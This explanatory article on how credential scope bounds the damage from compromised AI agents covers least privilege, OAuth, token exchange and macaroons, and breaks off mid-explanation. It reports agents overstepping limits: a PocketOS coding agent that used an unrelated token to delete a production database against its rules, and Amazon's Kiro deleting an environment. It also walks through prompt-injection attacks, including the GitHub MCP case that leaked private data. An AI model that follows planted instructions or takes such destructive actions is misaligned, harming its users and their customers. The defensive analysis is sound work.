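# The blast radius of a compromised AI agent: narrow scoped access compared with identity-level access

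## AI agents, credentials and the two kinds of access

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through other software. It reads a task, picks an operation such as searching a mailbox or editing a file, receives the result, and picks the next operation until it has finished. The operations available to it are its tools. A mailbox or code repository accepts only authorized requests, so somebody has to give the agent a credential, which is anything that proves a right to act, such as a password, a key, a token, or the session cookie that keeps a browser logged in.

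*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. The count covers only public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. A growing share of those tools change things in the world instead of only looking up information.

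The blast radius of a compromised component is the most damage it can do before someone stops it. For an agent, that depends largely on what its credentials let it do. An agent has scoped access when its credentials cover only named operations on named resources, such as reading one calendar. It has identity-level access when services treat it as its user and let it do whatever the user can do. An attacker who takes over an agent that can only read a calendar can see the appointments in it, while one who takes over an agent logged in to its user's email account can read or delete any message and send new ones.

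### How text becomes an action

A language model produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, is blunt about this: "The model never runs anything on its own." Other software does the running, in a cycle with five steps:

1. The developer's application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, with a description of the inputs each one takes.
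2. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs.
3. The application runs the operation.
4. The application sends the result back to the model, along with the conversation so far.
5. The cycle repeats from the second step until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason.

A few tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers, and the model may go through several rounds of tool use before the developer's application receives anything.

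The application usually adds the credential when it runs the operation. Suppose a user asks an agent to tell a client that a meeting has moved. The model outputs a request to send an email, with the client's address and a message. This request need not contain a password. The application turns it into a web request to the mail service and attaches an access token, a short-lived credential that software presents with each call. Model Context Protocol (2025) requires the token in every web request from the agent's side to the tool's side, even within a single session.

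The mail service then checks that the token is genuine, has not expired, and permits sending mail. It cannot check why the model chose to send this message or whether the user wanted it. The simplest credentials allow even fewer checks. A static key works for whoever presents it, and as Surapani and colleagues point out, the receiving service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a call that an attacker has induced. Better tokens carry a list of permissions, but a permission called "email.send" does not specify which recipient the user had in mind or which task the message serves.

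The token is issued under a grant, the recorded decision that gives an agent certain permissions. A user makes a grant by pressing "allow" on a consent screen, and a company administrator makes one by assigning a role. The scope of a grant is the set of operations, resources, times and amounts it covers. Access tokens expire quickly, so the software often also keeps a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it exchanges for new access tokens. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* uses the example of a stored credential named "Alice's Slack". If the developer supplies the details for renewal, Anthropic's servers fetch a new access token each time the old one expires, and Alice doesn't need to be present. The grant therefore lasts longer than any single token, whatever technical standard the token follows.

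### Compromise with and without an attacker

A compromised agent is one that no longer acts as its user intends. The best-known cause is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. This is possible because the agent loop returns tool results to the model as text, in the same conversation as the user's request, and the model cannot reliably distinguish material to work on from instructions to follow. Anyone who can write an email, web page or support ticket that the agent will read can therefore insert instructions into that conversation.

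A user might ask an agent to summarize the morning's mail. One message contains an instruction, hidden in white type on a white background, to forward all invoices to an outside address. If the model follows it, the model generates a well-formed request, the application attaches the user's token, and the mail service forwards the invoices. The attacker doesn't have to steal a password or break into a machine.

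An agent can also go wrong without being attacked. Microsoft's security guidance for organisations that deploy agents describes a case in which an agent automates a repair and modifies or deletes something it should have left alone. The model may have misread the request, or pursued the goal in a way its user would have forbidden.

It makes sense to count both hijacked and mistaken agents as compromised, because their deletion requests carry the same token, which permits the same deletions. The worst possible outcome is therefore the same, but an attacker is more likely to cause it, because an attacker looks for the most valuable records and a confused agent hits them only by chance. A limit on the credential works against both, whereas a filter that catches hostile text does nothing about honest mistakes. Without assuming that models are malicious, Surapani and colleagues assume that they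 cannot be relied on to judge what they are allowed to do, so a system should treat a model's output as a proposal and leave the decision to other software. Microsoft likewise warns against relying on prompts, or on assurances that the agent will only do one thing, in place of a hard limit on permissions.

Where the credential is stored also matters once an agent is compromised. Under Model Context Protocol (2026), authorization is optional, and a tool that runs as a local program takes its credentials from its environment, the set of named values that an operating system passes to a program when it starts. An agent that can run commands on the same machine may be able to read those credentials. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post about the company's hosted agent service, describes an early design in which code written by the model ran in the same container as the credentials.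 An attacker only had to get the model to read its environment, and could then use the credentials to start new sessions with no restrictions.

Anthropic's engineers moved the tokens out of the agent's reach. For many outside services, the agent now sends its request to a proxy, a go-between program that fetches the right credential from a separate store and makes the call. A hijacked agent cannot leak these tokens because it never holds them, but it can still send harmful requests, and the proxy will carry out any that its checks and the token allow.

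### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing file was in the compiler's directory, and one customer gave its name. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

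Hardy traced the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had its own permission to write in the directory and whatever permissions the customer brought, but it could not specify which it was using for a given file. A deputy in this sense is a program that acts for others, and it becomes confused when someone with less authority gets it to use its own on their behalf.

An agent that reads a hostile email is in much the same position. The sender has no right to forward the user's invoices, but gets the agent, which has that right, to forward them. Surapani and colleagues therefore classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy. Hardy's remedy, however, is less reliable for agents than for compilers. He wanted the compiler to hold a separate, unforgeable permission for each file and to present the customer's own permission whenever it wrote to the customer's file.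 That works for a compiler because its programmers decide in advance which permission goes with which kind of output. In an agent, the model may make that choice while it runs, and the hostile text can influence the choice. The model may therefore still misuse a permission even when each one is kept separate, but it cannot misuse a permission that the agent lacks.

This is the argument for least privilege, the principle that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975, and claimed that its main benefit was to limit the damage from accidents and errors.

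### How agents come to hold identity-level access

People who give an agent all of their own access usually do so because the broad credential already exists and a narrow one takes work to create. Few set out to grant that much access.

An agent can also gain access through a browser where the user is already logged in, which is the easiest case to overlook. Anthropic and other developers offer tools that let a model control a browser or a whole desktop. When a person logs in to a website, the site typically gives the browser a session cookie, which the browser sends with every later request to that site. An agent using the same browser needs no credential of its own because the browser sends the cookie with the agent's requests too. The agent can immediately use every site where the user is logged in, except for steps that require entering the password again or a code from a phone.

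A password store gives an agent even wider access. An agent that can open its user's password manager, or a file of the user's keys, can log in to accounts unrelated to its task, including some the user may have forgotten.

Many static keys give access to a whole account, sometimes because the service offers no narrower option and sometimes because the developer granted every permission to avoid errors later. Such a key is a single line of text in a settings file, and an agent that holds it has full access to the account for as long as the key is valid.

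In companies, an agent usually gets identity-level access through an employee's role, which lists what the employee may do across the company's systems. An agent that runs under her login inherits all of those permissions. Her role has to cover everything she might need over a year, including in rare emergencies, while the agent may need only the permissions for one afternoon's task.

In each of these cases, the service attributes the agent's requests to the user. Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore the unit of accountability. Under identity-level access, the user and the agent share one principal, so the service has no separate entry for the agent on which to set limits.

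In a delegated grant, the user authorises a particular application to do certain things in her account. The service records that decision and issues tokens under it, so the agent has its own entry while still acting for the user. The other common arrangement is to give the agent its own account, with a name, a login and a role. Microsoft recommends a dedicated identity of this kind, with a named human owner and a written purpose. It also notes that teams consistently fail to decide whether an agent acts under its own identity, a delegated part of the user's, or some mixture. As a result, the logs available after an incident record which tool the agent called but not who authorised the call or under what role.

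### How much a credential opens, and whether the agent shares it

An agent's credential may give broad or narrow access, and it may or may not belong to that agent alone. These two properties are independent, and all four combinations occur, so a delegated grant or a separate account is not safe in itself.

| | Only this agent uses the credential | The user or other agents use it too |
|---|---|---|
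| **Narrow** | A token that lets one scheduling agent read one calendar | A key that can only read a table of sales figures, shared by five reporting agents |
| **Broad** | A repair agent's own account, with an administrator role over all of a company's systems | The user's logged-in browser, or the password to her main account |

Narrow access limits the damage if an attacker takes over one of the five reporting agents, because its key gives access only to the sales figures. But all five agents share that key, so the company cannot withdraw it without stopping the other four, and its logs may not show which agent made the suspicious calls. Microsoft says that shared secrets erase accountability and make revocation, the withdrawal of a credential or grant, slow and incomplete.

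Because the repair agent has its own account, an administrator can disable it without interrupting any employee or other agent. Until then, the agent is a full administrator and can delete accounts or change permissions across the company faster than most people would notice. Having a separate account does not prevent this. Microsoft says the fastest way to create long-term risk is to give an agent an Owner or Admin role to get a trial moving, then leave the role in place once the trial works. In a milder version, a team gives a broad "Reader" role to an agent that only looks for faults, and later grants it more access than it needs to fix them.

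An agent that works through the user's browser can do whatever the user can do on any site where they are logged in, and ending the sessions it uses also logs the user out.

Which cell an arrangement belongs in depends on how much access it gives and how many agents use it, not on its name. A delegated grant that covers all of a user's mail and files is separate but broad. The credential called "Alice's Slack" would count as shared if several of Alice's agents used it, even if it allowed very little. An agent's own account stops being separate once someone copies its key into a second agent.

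The narrowness of a scope is also harder to judge than it looks, because it depends on an estimate of what the agent could do with its permissions. Anthropic says of its own service that a narrow scope assumes there are things Claude cannot do with a limited token, and Claude keeps getting more capable. Its engineers preferred not to give the agent the token at all. That removes the risk of theft, but someone still has to decide what the token should permit.

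The estimate gets harder with every tool the agent has. Suppose an agent can reach its user's mailbox, documents, support tickets and source code. Microsoft notes that each connection may seem harmless when reviewed separately, yet the agent can combine data and actions across them in ways no one approved as a whole. Four narrow credentials can together give the agent broad access. The estimate should therefore cover the agent's reach, meaning every operation it can perform on each resource, directly or through other credentials it can find.

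## How far a compromised agent can reach

An agent's reach is a set of pairs, each made up of an operation and the resource it acts on, such as reading Alice's calendar or deleting the sales database. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's "effective authority" as a set of such pairs. The set includes any operation on a resource that the agent can carry out through a tool server, a program that offers tools to an agent and often holds the credentials for them.

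A compromised agent can usually reach more than its own permissions cover. Suppose a coding agent has a token for reading one repository and can also run commands on a developer's laptop. If a text file on the laptop contains a key to the company's cloud account, the agent can do everything that key permits, even though nobody meant it to have the key. Likewise, if the agent can call a tool server that holds a broad credential, it can do anything the server will do on request.

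To work out the reach of a particular agent, its owner can go through four steps:

1. List the credentials the agent uses, and the operations each service accepts from them.
2. List the places the agent can read, such as files, environment variables, browser profiles and password stores, and look there for other credentials.
3. Check with each service what those credentials permit, since a credential's name or original purpose is not a reliable guide.
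4. Add whatever the agent's tool servers can do with credentials of their own.

The resulting list will probably be too short. Parkinson and colleagues point out that whoever issues credentials can measure only the authority they have issued. Credentials left inside tools, tokens kept by tool servers, and confused deputies all add to what the agent can do, and the paper treats how to count them soundly as an open research question. The agent's reach can also grow during an incident if one account gives it a way into others.

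### A GitHub token that opens 2,400 pairs

Parkinson and colleagues use the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a website where people store code in repositories, report bugs by opening "issues" and propose code changes through "pull requests". The assistant works through GitHub's own tool server, and its user has given it a classic personal access token with the "repo" permission. That token gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and they work in all of the user's repositories.

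Suppose the user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository. The task needs two read-only tools on that repository, or two tool-repository pairs. If the user can access 60 repositories, the token gives the agent access to 40 tools on each, or 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs. That is 1,200 times as many as the task needs, and 960 of them allow the agent to change something.

The figure of 60 is an assumption, and a user with five repositories would have only 200 pairs. The multiplication also treats every tool as specific to one repository, though some, such as a tool that searches all of GitHub, are not. But the excess grows with each repository the user joins, while the task still needs two pairs.

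GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, which a user can limit to chosen repositories and read-only access. By the same count, a read-only token for the one repository would open at most 24 pairs, because 24 of the 40 tools cannot write. That is still twelve times what the task needs, but it removes 99% of the pairs, including every pair that can write and every pair in the user's other repositories.

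Excess permissions were common long before AI agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more privileges than they needed. They note that excess permissions persist because the people who hold them rarely use them. A hijacked agent, however, may use whichever permissions suit the attacker.

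### An upper bound on the loss

The number of pairs does not show how much their owner could lose. A simple upper bound takes into account the harm each pair could do, the speed of the agent, and the time before someone stops it:

**loss ≤ min( Σ h(p), a × t × m )**

Here h(p) is the most harm the agent could do with the pair p, however often it used that pair. The reach limit, Σ h(p), is the sum of this harm over all the pairs within reach. The agent takes at most *a* actions per minute for *t* minutes, and each action does at most *m* harm, so the time limit is *a* × *t* × *m*. The loss cannot exceed the smaller of the two limits.

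Suppose a compromised customer support agent can issue refunds on 500 accounts, up to $50 at a time and $200 in total for each account. These permissions cap the company's loss at 500 × $200 = $100,000. If the agent issues six refunds a minute, stopping it after ten minutes limits the loss to 6 × 10 × $50 = $3,000, because each refund is small. If it runs unnoticed over a weekend, for 62 hours, that rate would allow $1,116,000 in refunds, but its narrow scope still limits the loss to $100,000.

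An upper bound on the harm a compromised agent can do holds only if the estimates behind it account for combinations of permissions. Reading a private file does little harm if the agent can't send the contents anywhere, and posting on a public page does little harm if the agent has no secret information. An agent that can do both can publish the file, so scoring each permission separately makes the total too low. If the agent can also publish, the harm assigned to reading the file has to include the harm of publishing it.

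The owner can also easily underestimate *m* and *t*. One request counts as one action even when it deletes a whole folder or sets off further deletions. The time runs until the agent's calls fail, which can be after someone withdraws its credential. If the agent's reach grows during the incident, the owner has to add the new pairs to the sum.

### Value and reversibility

Suppose the company now gives its support agent permission to delete the customer database, which would cost $2 million to replace. This adds one pair to the 500 and raises the reach limit from $100,000 to $2.1 million. Detection no longer helps much, because the agent's first action could cost $2 million. Removing 400 of the refund accounts would lower the limit only to $2.02 million, while removing the deletion permission would return it to $100,000.

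The damage from an action depends as much on whether the company can undo it as on the value of the resource. If the database service keeps deleted data for two days and someone notices the deletion within that time, the company can restore the data, and work is interrupted for only a few hours. If the service erases the data at once and there is no other copy, the company loses the full $2 million. The agent can perform the same operation on the same resource in both cases, so counting operation-resource pairs does not distinguish them.

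Weighting the pairs by type of operation improves the count but does not solve this. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or permissions. They based the ordering on existing ones, such as GitHub's roles, which range from Read to Admin. The weights deliberately leave out confidentiality, so reading a public help page and reading a salary file both count as 1. They handle sensitive data with a separate rule that forbids an agent to combine it with untrusted input and a channel to the outside.

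Publishing secrets is the clearest example of harm that nobody can undo. The owner can delete the page, but cannot make readers forget it or recover the copies they made. An agent can publish secrets within seconds, so Parkinson and colleagues warn that their proposed budget for how much extra authority an agent holds, and for how long, limits exposure but not harm. They recommend that owners forbid operations whose misuse is irreversible, or require approval for each use.

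### How a public issue exposed private repositories

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) is the original report of an attack on an agent with a broad GitHub token. Invariant Labs sells security tools for agents, and its researchers staged the attack on repositories they had set up for the purpose. These included a public repository with a simple Pacman game and private ones with personal projects and sensitive information about their owner.

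Anyone can open an issue in a public GitHub repository, and the researchers opened one that contained a prompt injection. *GitHub MCP Exploited*, by the software developer Willison, quotes part of the text. The injection praised the project, complained that the project's author was not widely recognized, and gave instructions to fix this, which included reading the README file (the introductory text) of all the author's repositories.

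The rest of the attack took one ordinary request from the user, who asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Anthropic's desktop application, to look at the open issues in the Pacman repository. The agent read through the issues until it came to the planted one, then read data from the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request on the public repository, where anyone could read it. According to Invariant Labs, the pull request revealed the names of private projects and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America. The agent did not publish whole private repositories.

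By default, the application asks the user to confirm each tool call, so an attentive user could have stopped the attack. Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. It also says similar attacks would affect any agent that uses GitHub's tool server, whichever model it runs. The demonstration dates from May 2025 and does not show how often a current model would follow the same instructions. A model that resisted them more often would still have the same reach and leak the same data whenever it failed.

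heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach the private data because GitHub's tool server works through the user's account. The attack did not rely on a bug in the server. Willison describes the danger as a combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. The attack needed only a few of the 2,400 pairs: reading issues in the public repository, reading files in the private ones, and writing to the public one.

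Parkinson and colleagues say that a fine-grained token with read access to the one repository would have prevented the attack. The agent could still have followed the planted instructions, but GitHub would have refused its requests for private files. A less strict token, with read and write access to the Pacman repository alone, might also have been enough, since the attacker could have tampered with the game but not exposed the owner's salary. A token that could read every repository and write to none would have blocked the pull request, but the agent might have sent the data out through another tool, such as a web browser.

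Invariant Labs also recommends limiting agents to the repositories they need, but argues that token permissions are often too rigid for useful work. It promotes its own product, which can limit an agent to one repository per session. That limit would also have stopped the attack, because the agent had to go from the public repository to the private ones. The company has a commercial reason to criticize tokens, but its complaint has some basis. Parkinson and colleagues similarly note that the same user's next task may be to repair some code, which needs write access, and the one after that may need a different repository.

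### The PocketOS deletion

In the GitHub attack, the user had given the agent its token. In April 2026, with no attacker involved, an agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, used a token that nobody had given it.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes an incident involving the AI agent built into the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it came across credentials that did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

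The agent needed a token for this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for every operation in its API, including deleting volumes. The agent sent one request with a volume's identifier, and Railway deleted the volume immediately. The volume contained the production database, which PocketOS's customers used every day, along with its backups. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

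The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), which reproduces a press report, dates the deletion to Friday 25 April. That Friday was the 24th, which fits Crane's account. On Saturday, people arrived to pick up rental cars, but the rental businesses had no record of them. The most recent backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

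Railway recovered all of the customer's data, according to the company's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps separate backups at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. The agent's request had set off further deletions that made the ordinary backups appear unavailable to the customer.

The agent's speed hardly affected how much could be lost, since it made one destructive call and nobody could have withdrawn the token within nine seconds. The possible loss depended on how much harm one call could do, which differed between Railway's website and its API. A customer who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to reverse it, while the same deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. An agent with the same token can still request the deletion, but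 its owner can now reverse it within that time.

### Which Railway token would have refused the call

According to Abdelwahab, Railway offers four levels of access to its API. The token the agent found at PocketOS had the broadest. The table shows what each level covers and what would probably have happened if the agent had found a token of that level.

| Level | What it covers | Would it have refused the deletion? |
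|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything in the account, across all its workspaces | No, this is the level the agent used |
| Workspace | One workspace | Probably not, unless the database was in a different workspace |
| Project | One project, or one environment within it | Only if the volume was outside that project or environment |
| OAuth | Permissions that a user has explicitly granted to an outside application | Yes, if the user had not granted permission to delete volumes |

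With a project token limited to the staging environment, where the agent was working, the call would have failed if the volume belonged only to production. But PocketOS had created the token the agent used to manage domains, the web addresses through which people reach a service, and that job probably required access to production. A token limited to production would still have covered the database.

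PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains. The workspace and project levels, as Abdelwahab describes them, limit which resources a token covers but not which operations it can perform. OAuth, a standard for delegating access, offers more detailed permissions, but Railway designed that option for outside applications that act for a user, not for a developer's own scripts. Abdelwahab says that the right scope already existed and PocketOS's token did not use it. A token covering fewer resources was available, but he does not identify an ordinary token that would have allowed domain changes and refused the deletion.

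Crane overstates his case in the other direction when he writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that every token effectively gives administrator access. Railway's list contradicts him on environments and resources, but not on operations, at least for the tokens that developers create for themselves.

### Who was at fault at PocketOS

Crane blames Railway and Cursor. He says Railway gave no warning of how much the token could do, asked for no confirmation before the deletion, and kept the backups in the same volume as the data. He also says the protections Cursor advertised against destructive commands did not work. The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked it to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed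 the rules it had broken.

He presents this reply as a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did. A language model writes such an explanation after the event and can produce a plausible one from its instructions and the conversation. The deletion is better evidence for his wider point that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the token system and the API must enforce the limits.

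Abdelwahab replies that the API treated the agent's request like one from any other program with a valid token. Automated deployment scripts depend on this behaviour. Nobody had told the agent to delete the volume, and he attributes that decision to the agent. But he concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required. Crane reports that Railway's chief executive said on the day that such a deletion should not be possible.

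Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as a text message to the owner. This would have stopped the agent, but it would also interrupt every script that deletes storage legitimately. Railway's chosen delay lets those scripts run and still leaves time to undo a mistake if somebody notices it within 48 hours.

PocketOS was also partly responsible. It left a long-lived token in a file that its agent could read, and it had no recent backup outside Railway. Crane says the company would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do, which is believable given what Railway concedes about its token process. Not knowing is a weaker excuse for the lack of a recent outside backup, because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups, though Crane complains that this warning was hard to find.

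Railway could have prevented the loss most reliably because it controlled what the token permitted and whether a deletion could be undone. A better model or a stricter prompt might have made the agent less likely to delete the volume, but the token would still have been on the disk, where another agent could find it.

### The AWS outage of December 2025

An agent at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, reportedly received an engineer's permissions directly. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* summarizes the Financial Times's February 2026 report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes in mid-December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers used was interrupted for 13 hours.

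The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds, from the same report, that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers involved also did not need a second person's approval before making changes, which AWS would normally require. If this is accurate, Kiro had identity-level access without the check by a colleague that usually accompanies an engineer's access.

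Amazon published a rebuttal the day after the report appeared. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that helps customers track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 geographic regions. Amazon said no customer had contacted it about the event and that it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. It also told the Financial Times, as quoted by The Decoder, that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorization by default before it acts.

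Amazon's rebuttal leaves some facts unclear. Amazon calls the interruption brief but does not say how long it lasted. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that the company neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted an environment. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving an AI tool, and Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company had not denied that it occurred.

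Critics objected to the phrase "user error". Quinn (2026), who advises companies on their AWS bills, accuses Amazon in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* of blaming its engineers to protect the reputation of an AI product. He says a healthy engineering organization would admit that the tool contributed and explain what changes it was making in response. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that neither a person nor an AI tool should have that much access to production without peer review.

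Amazon and Middleton both say that the engineer had more access than was appropriate, and both favour review by a second person. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the same environment by hand, so the worst possible outcome was the same whether a person or an agent used the role.

People can still disagree about how likely the deletion was. An engineer fixing a fault in a running service may hesitate to delete the whole environment, or may mention the plan to a colleague first. According to The Decoder, Amazon called the AI tools' involvement a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. Testing that claim would require error rates for comparable work with and without the tools, which one outage cannot provide.

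The same argument came up again in March 2026 over separate faults on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon said only one of them involved AI tools. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that the reference was deleted before the staff meeting about the incidents.

The damage in an actual incident is only a lower limit on what the same credentials would have allowed. In the December outage, Kiro interrupted only a cost-tracking tool, but neither Amazon's statement nor the press reports describe what else the engineer's role would have let it delete. At PocketOS, the agent deleted one volume with a token that covered every workspace in the account.

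## How a narrow grant is issued and enforced

PocketOS needed a token for only one job, but the one it had covered its whole account. To issue a narrower token, a service needs a precise way to describe the job, as well as software that blocks everything else. Suppose a café owner tells her agent to pay her coffee supplier up to 50 euros today. Her bank uses OAuth, the standard for delegating access, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains and has extended several times.

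The bank runs an authorization server, which asks customers for consent and issues tokens, and a payment server, which moves the money. The agent's request involves both:

1. The agent's application opens the bank's consent page in the owner's browser and states what access it wants.
2. The owner logs in at the bank and approves. The application never receives her password.
3. The authorization server records the grant and sends the application a short-lived code.
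4. The application exchanges the code for an access token, and often a refresh token as well.
5. The application attaches the access token to the payment request, and the payment server checks the token before it pays.

The payment server has no access to the conversation between the owner and her agent, so it can enforce the 50-euro limit only if the grant includes that limit and the server receives it with the token.

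### Scopes and resource indicators

In basic OAuth, the application requests access using short labels called scopes, such as "email" or "channels:read". These labels specify much less than the full scope of a grant, which also includes amounts and times. The café owner's bank might offer a label called "payments". If she approves it, the agent can pay anyone any amount within the bank's existing limits on her account. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, say that such labels are sufficient for a request to read someone's profile, but not for a transfer of 45 euros to one merchant.

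The labels also don't usually specify where the token is valid. If a company runs both an email service and a file store, a token labelled "read" might work at either. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig) adds a field in which the application names the service it wants to use, normally by its web address. The authorization server can then restrict the token to that service.

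Naming the intended service in each token limits the damage when one of the services is compromised. Suppose the bank also runs an invoicing service that accepts tokens from the same authorization server, and an attacker breaks into it. The attacker can collect every token that customers' agents present there. If those tokens name only the invoicing service, the payment server will reject them.

An application can name several services in one request, but Campbell and colleagues advise against it. The resulting token carries every requested permission at every named service, and any of those services can use it at the others. They also note that narrowing an access token does not narrow the refresh token behind it, which still covers everything the user originally approved. An agent with an access token for only the calendar can still reach the contacts if it can read a refresh token that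 covers both.

### Writing the payment into the grant

A rich authorization request replaces the label with a structured description. The application states the type of access, such as starting a payment, and fills in the fields that the bank has defined for that type. The bank can show those details on the consent page, so the owner sees the payee and the amount before she approves. Her request might translate into a grant like this:

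| Part of the owner's request | How the grant can record it | A call it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay" | Permission to start a payment | Reading her past transactions |
| "Up to 50 euros" | A maximum amount and a currency | A payment of 51 euros |
| "This supplier" | The supplier's name and account number | A payment to any other account |
| "Today" | An expiry time | A payment tomorrow |

Lodderstedt and colleagues give a similar example, a transfer of 123.50 euros to "Merchant A". Their example has an exact amount, so a bank that wants to offer a maximum would have to define that field itself and decide whether "up to 50 euros" applies to each payment or to their total. If the payment server checks each payment separately, a hijacked agent can send the supplier 50 euros twenty times, or 1,000 euros in all. To prevent this, the server has to keep a running total for the grant.

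Combining fields can also make a grant wider than it looks. A request that lists "read" and "write" alongside "contacts" and "photos" covers all four combinations. An application that only needs to read contacts and write photos has to send two separate descriptions. A mistake in a field name is less dangerous, because the authorization server must reject unrecognized fields rather than ignore them.

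The freedom to define fields makes it hard to write general software for narrowing grants. At one service, permission to write may include permission to read, while another service treats them separately. Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore say there is no standard way to compare any two requests and determine which is narrower. Each service has to write its own rules for this. Applications also have no standard way to find out which fields a service expects. Developers currently have to learn the format through a separate arrangement with the service, so Zehavi (2026) proposes a standard method in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*. Needing a separate arrangement is a particular obstacle for an agent that encounters a service for the first time.

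### Recording who acts for whom

The café owner's agent might hand the payment to a second agent that only handles payments. If the first agent passes on its own token, the bank cannot tell the two agents apart. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) describes how the second agent can instead get its own token from the authorization server.

The request for the new token can include two tokens, one representing the owner and the other the sub-agent. The authorization server can then issue a token that names the owner as the person whose rights it carries and the sub-agent as the party using them. Jones calls this delegation. If the request includes only the owner's token, the result is impersonation, and the payment server treats the sub-agent as the owner. An impersonating agent can still have narrow permissions, such as one payment to one supplier, but the payment server's log will attribute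 that payment to the owner.

When agents pass a job along several times, the token can list the earlier agents for information. Under the standard, the payment server must consider only the current agent when it decides whether to accept a request. A bank that follows the standard therefore cannot refuse a payment just because a suspicious agent appears earlier in the chain.

Token exchange can produce a narrower token, but the standard does not require it to, and the original token normally remains valid. If the authorization server does not check who is asking, anyone who has stolen one token can exchange it for others. A service can reduce this risk by specifying in the original token which party may act for the user.

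Several drafts submitted to the IETF in 2026 try to fill the remaining gaps. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the token exchange standard has no common rules for preserving and validating the history from one exchange to the next. *SPICE-ACTOR-CHAINS* (IETF, 2026) describes the same problem in systems built on the Model Context Protocol. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) adds that there is no consistent format for agents that act for users across organizations. These are proposals, so a company cannot assume another company's software follows them.

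### Narrowing a token without asking the issuer

With token exchange, an agent has to contact the authorization server each time it wants a narrower token. With a macaroon, a type of token that Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, the agent can narrow the permission itself before passing the token on, and the receiver cannot widen it again. This one-way narrowing is called attenuation.

A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of conditions, and a signature. To compute the signature, the issuer uses HMAC, a function that turns a key and a text into a short code. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce the right code for a text, or work backwards from the code to the key. The signatures form a chain:

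**s₀ = HMAC(K, id)**

**sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)**

K is a secret key that the bank keeps, id identifies the grant, and cᵢ is the i-th condition. Each signature becomes the key for the next one. Whoever receives the macaroon gets the identifier and all the conditions, but only the latest signature.

In the café example, the bank and the main agent each add one condition:

1. The bank computes s₀ from K and the identifier "grant 417". It adds the condition c₁, "pay the coffee supplier at most 50 euros today", and computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁). The main agent receives the identifier, c₁ and s₁.
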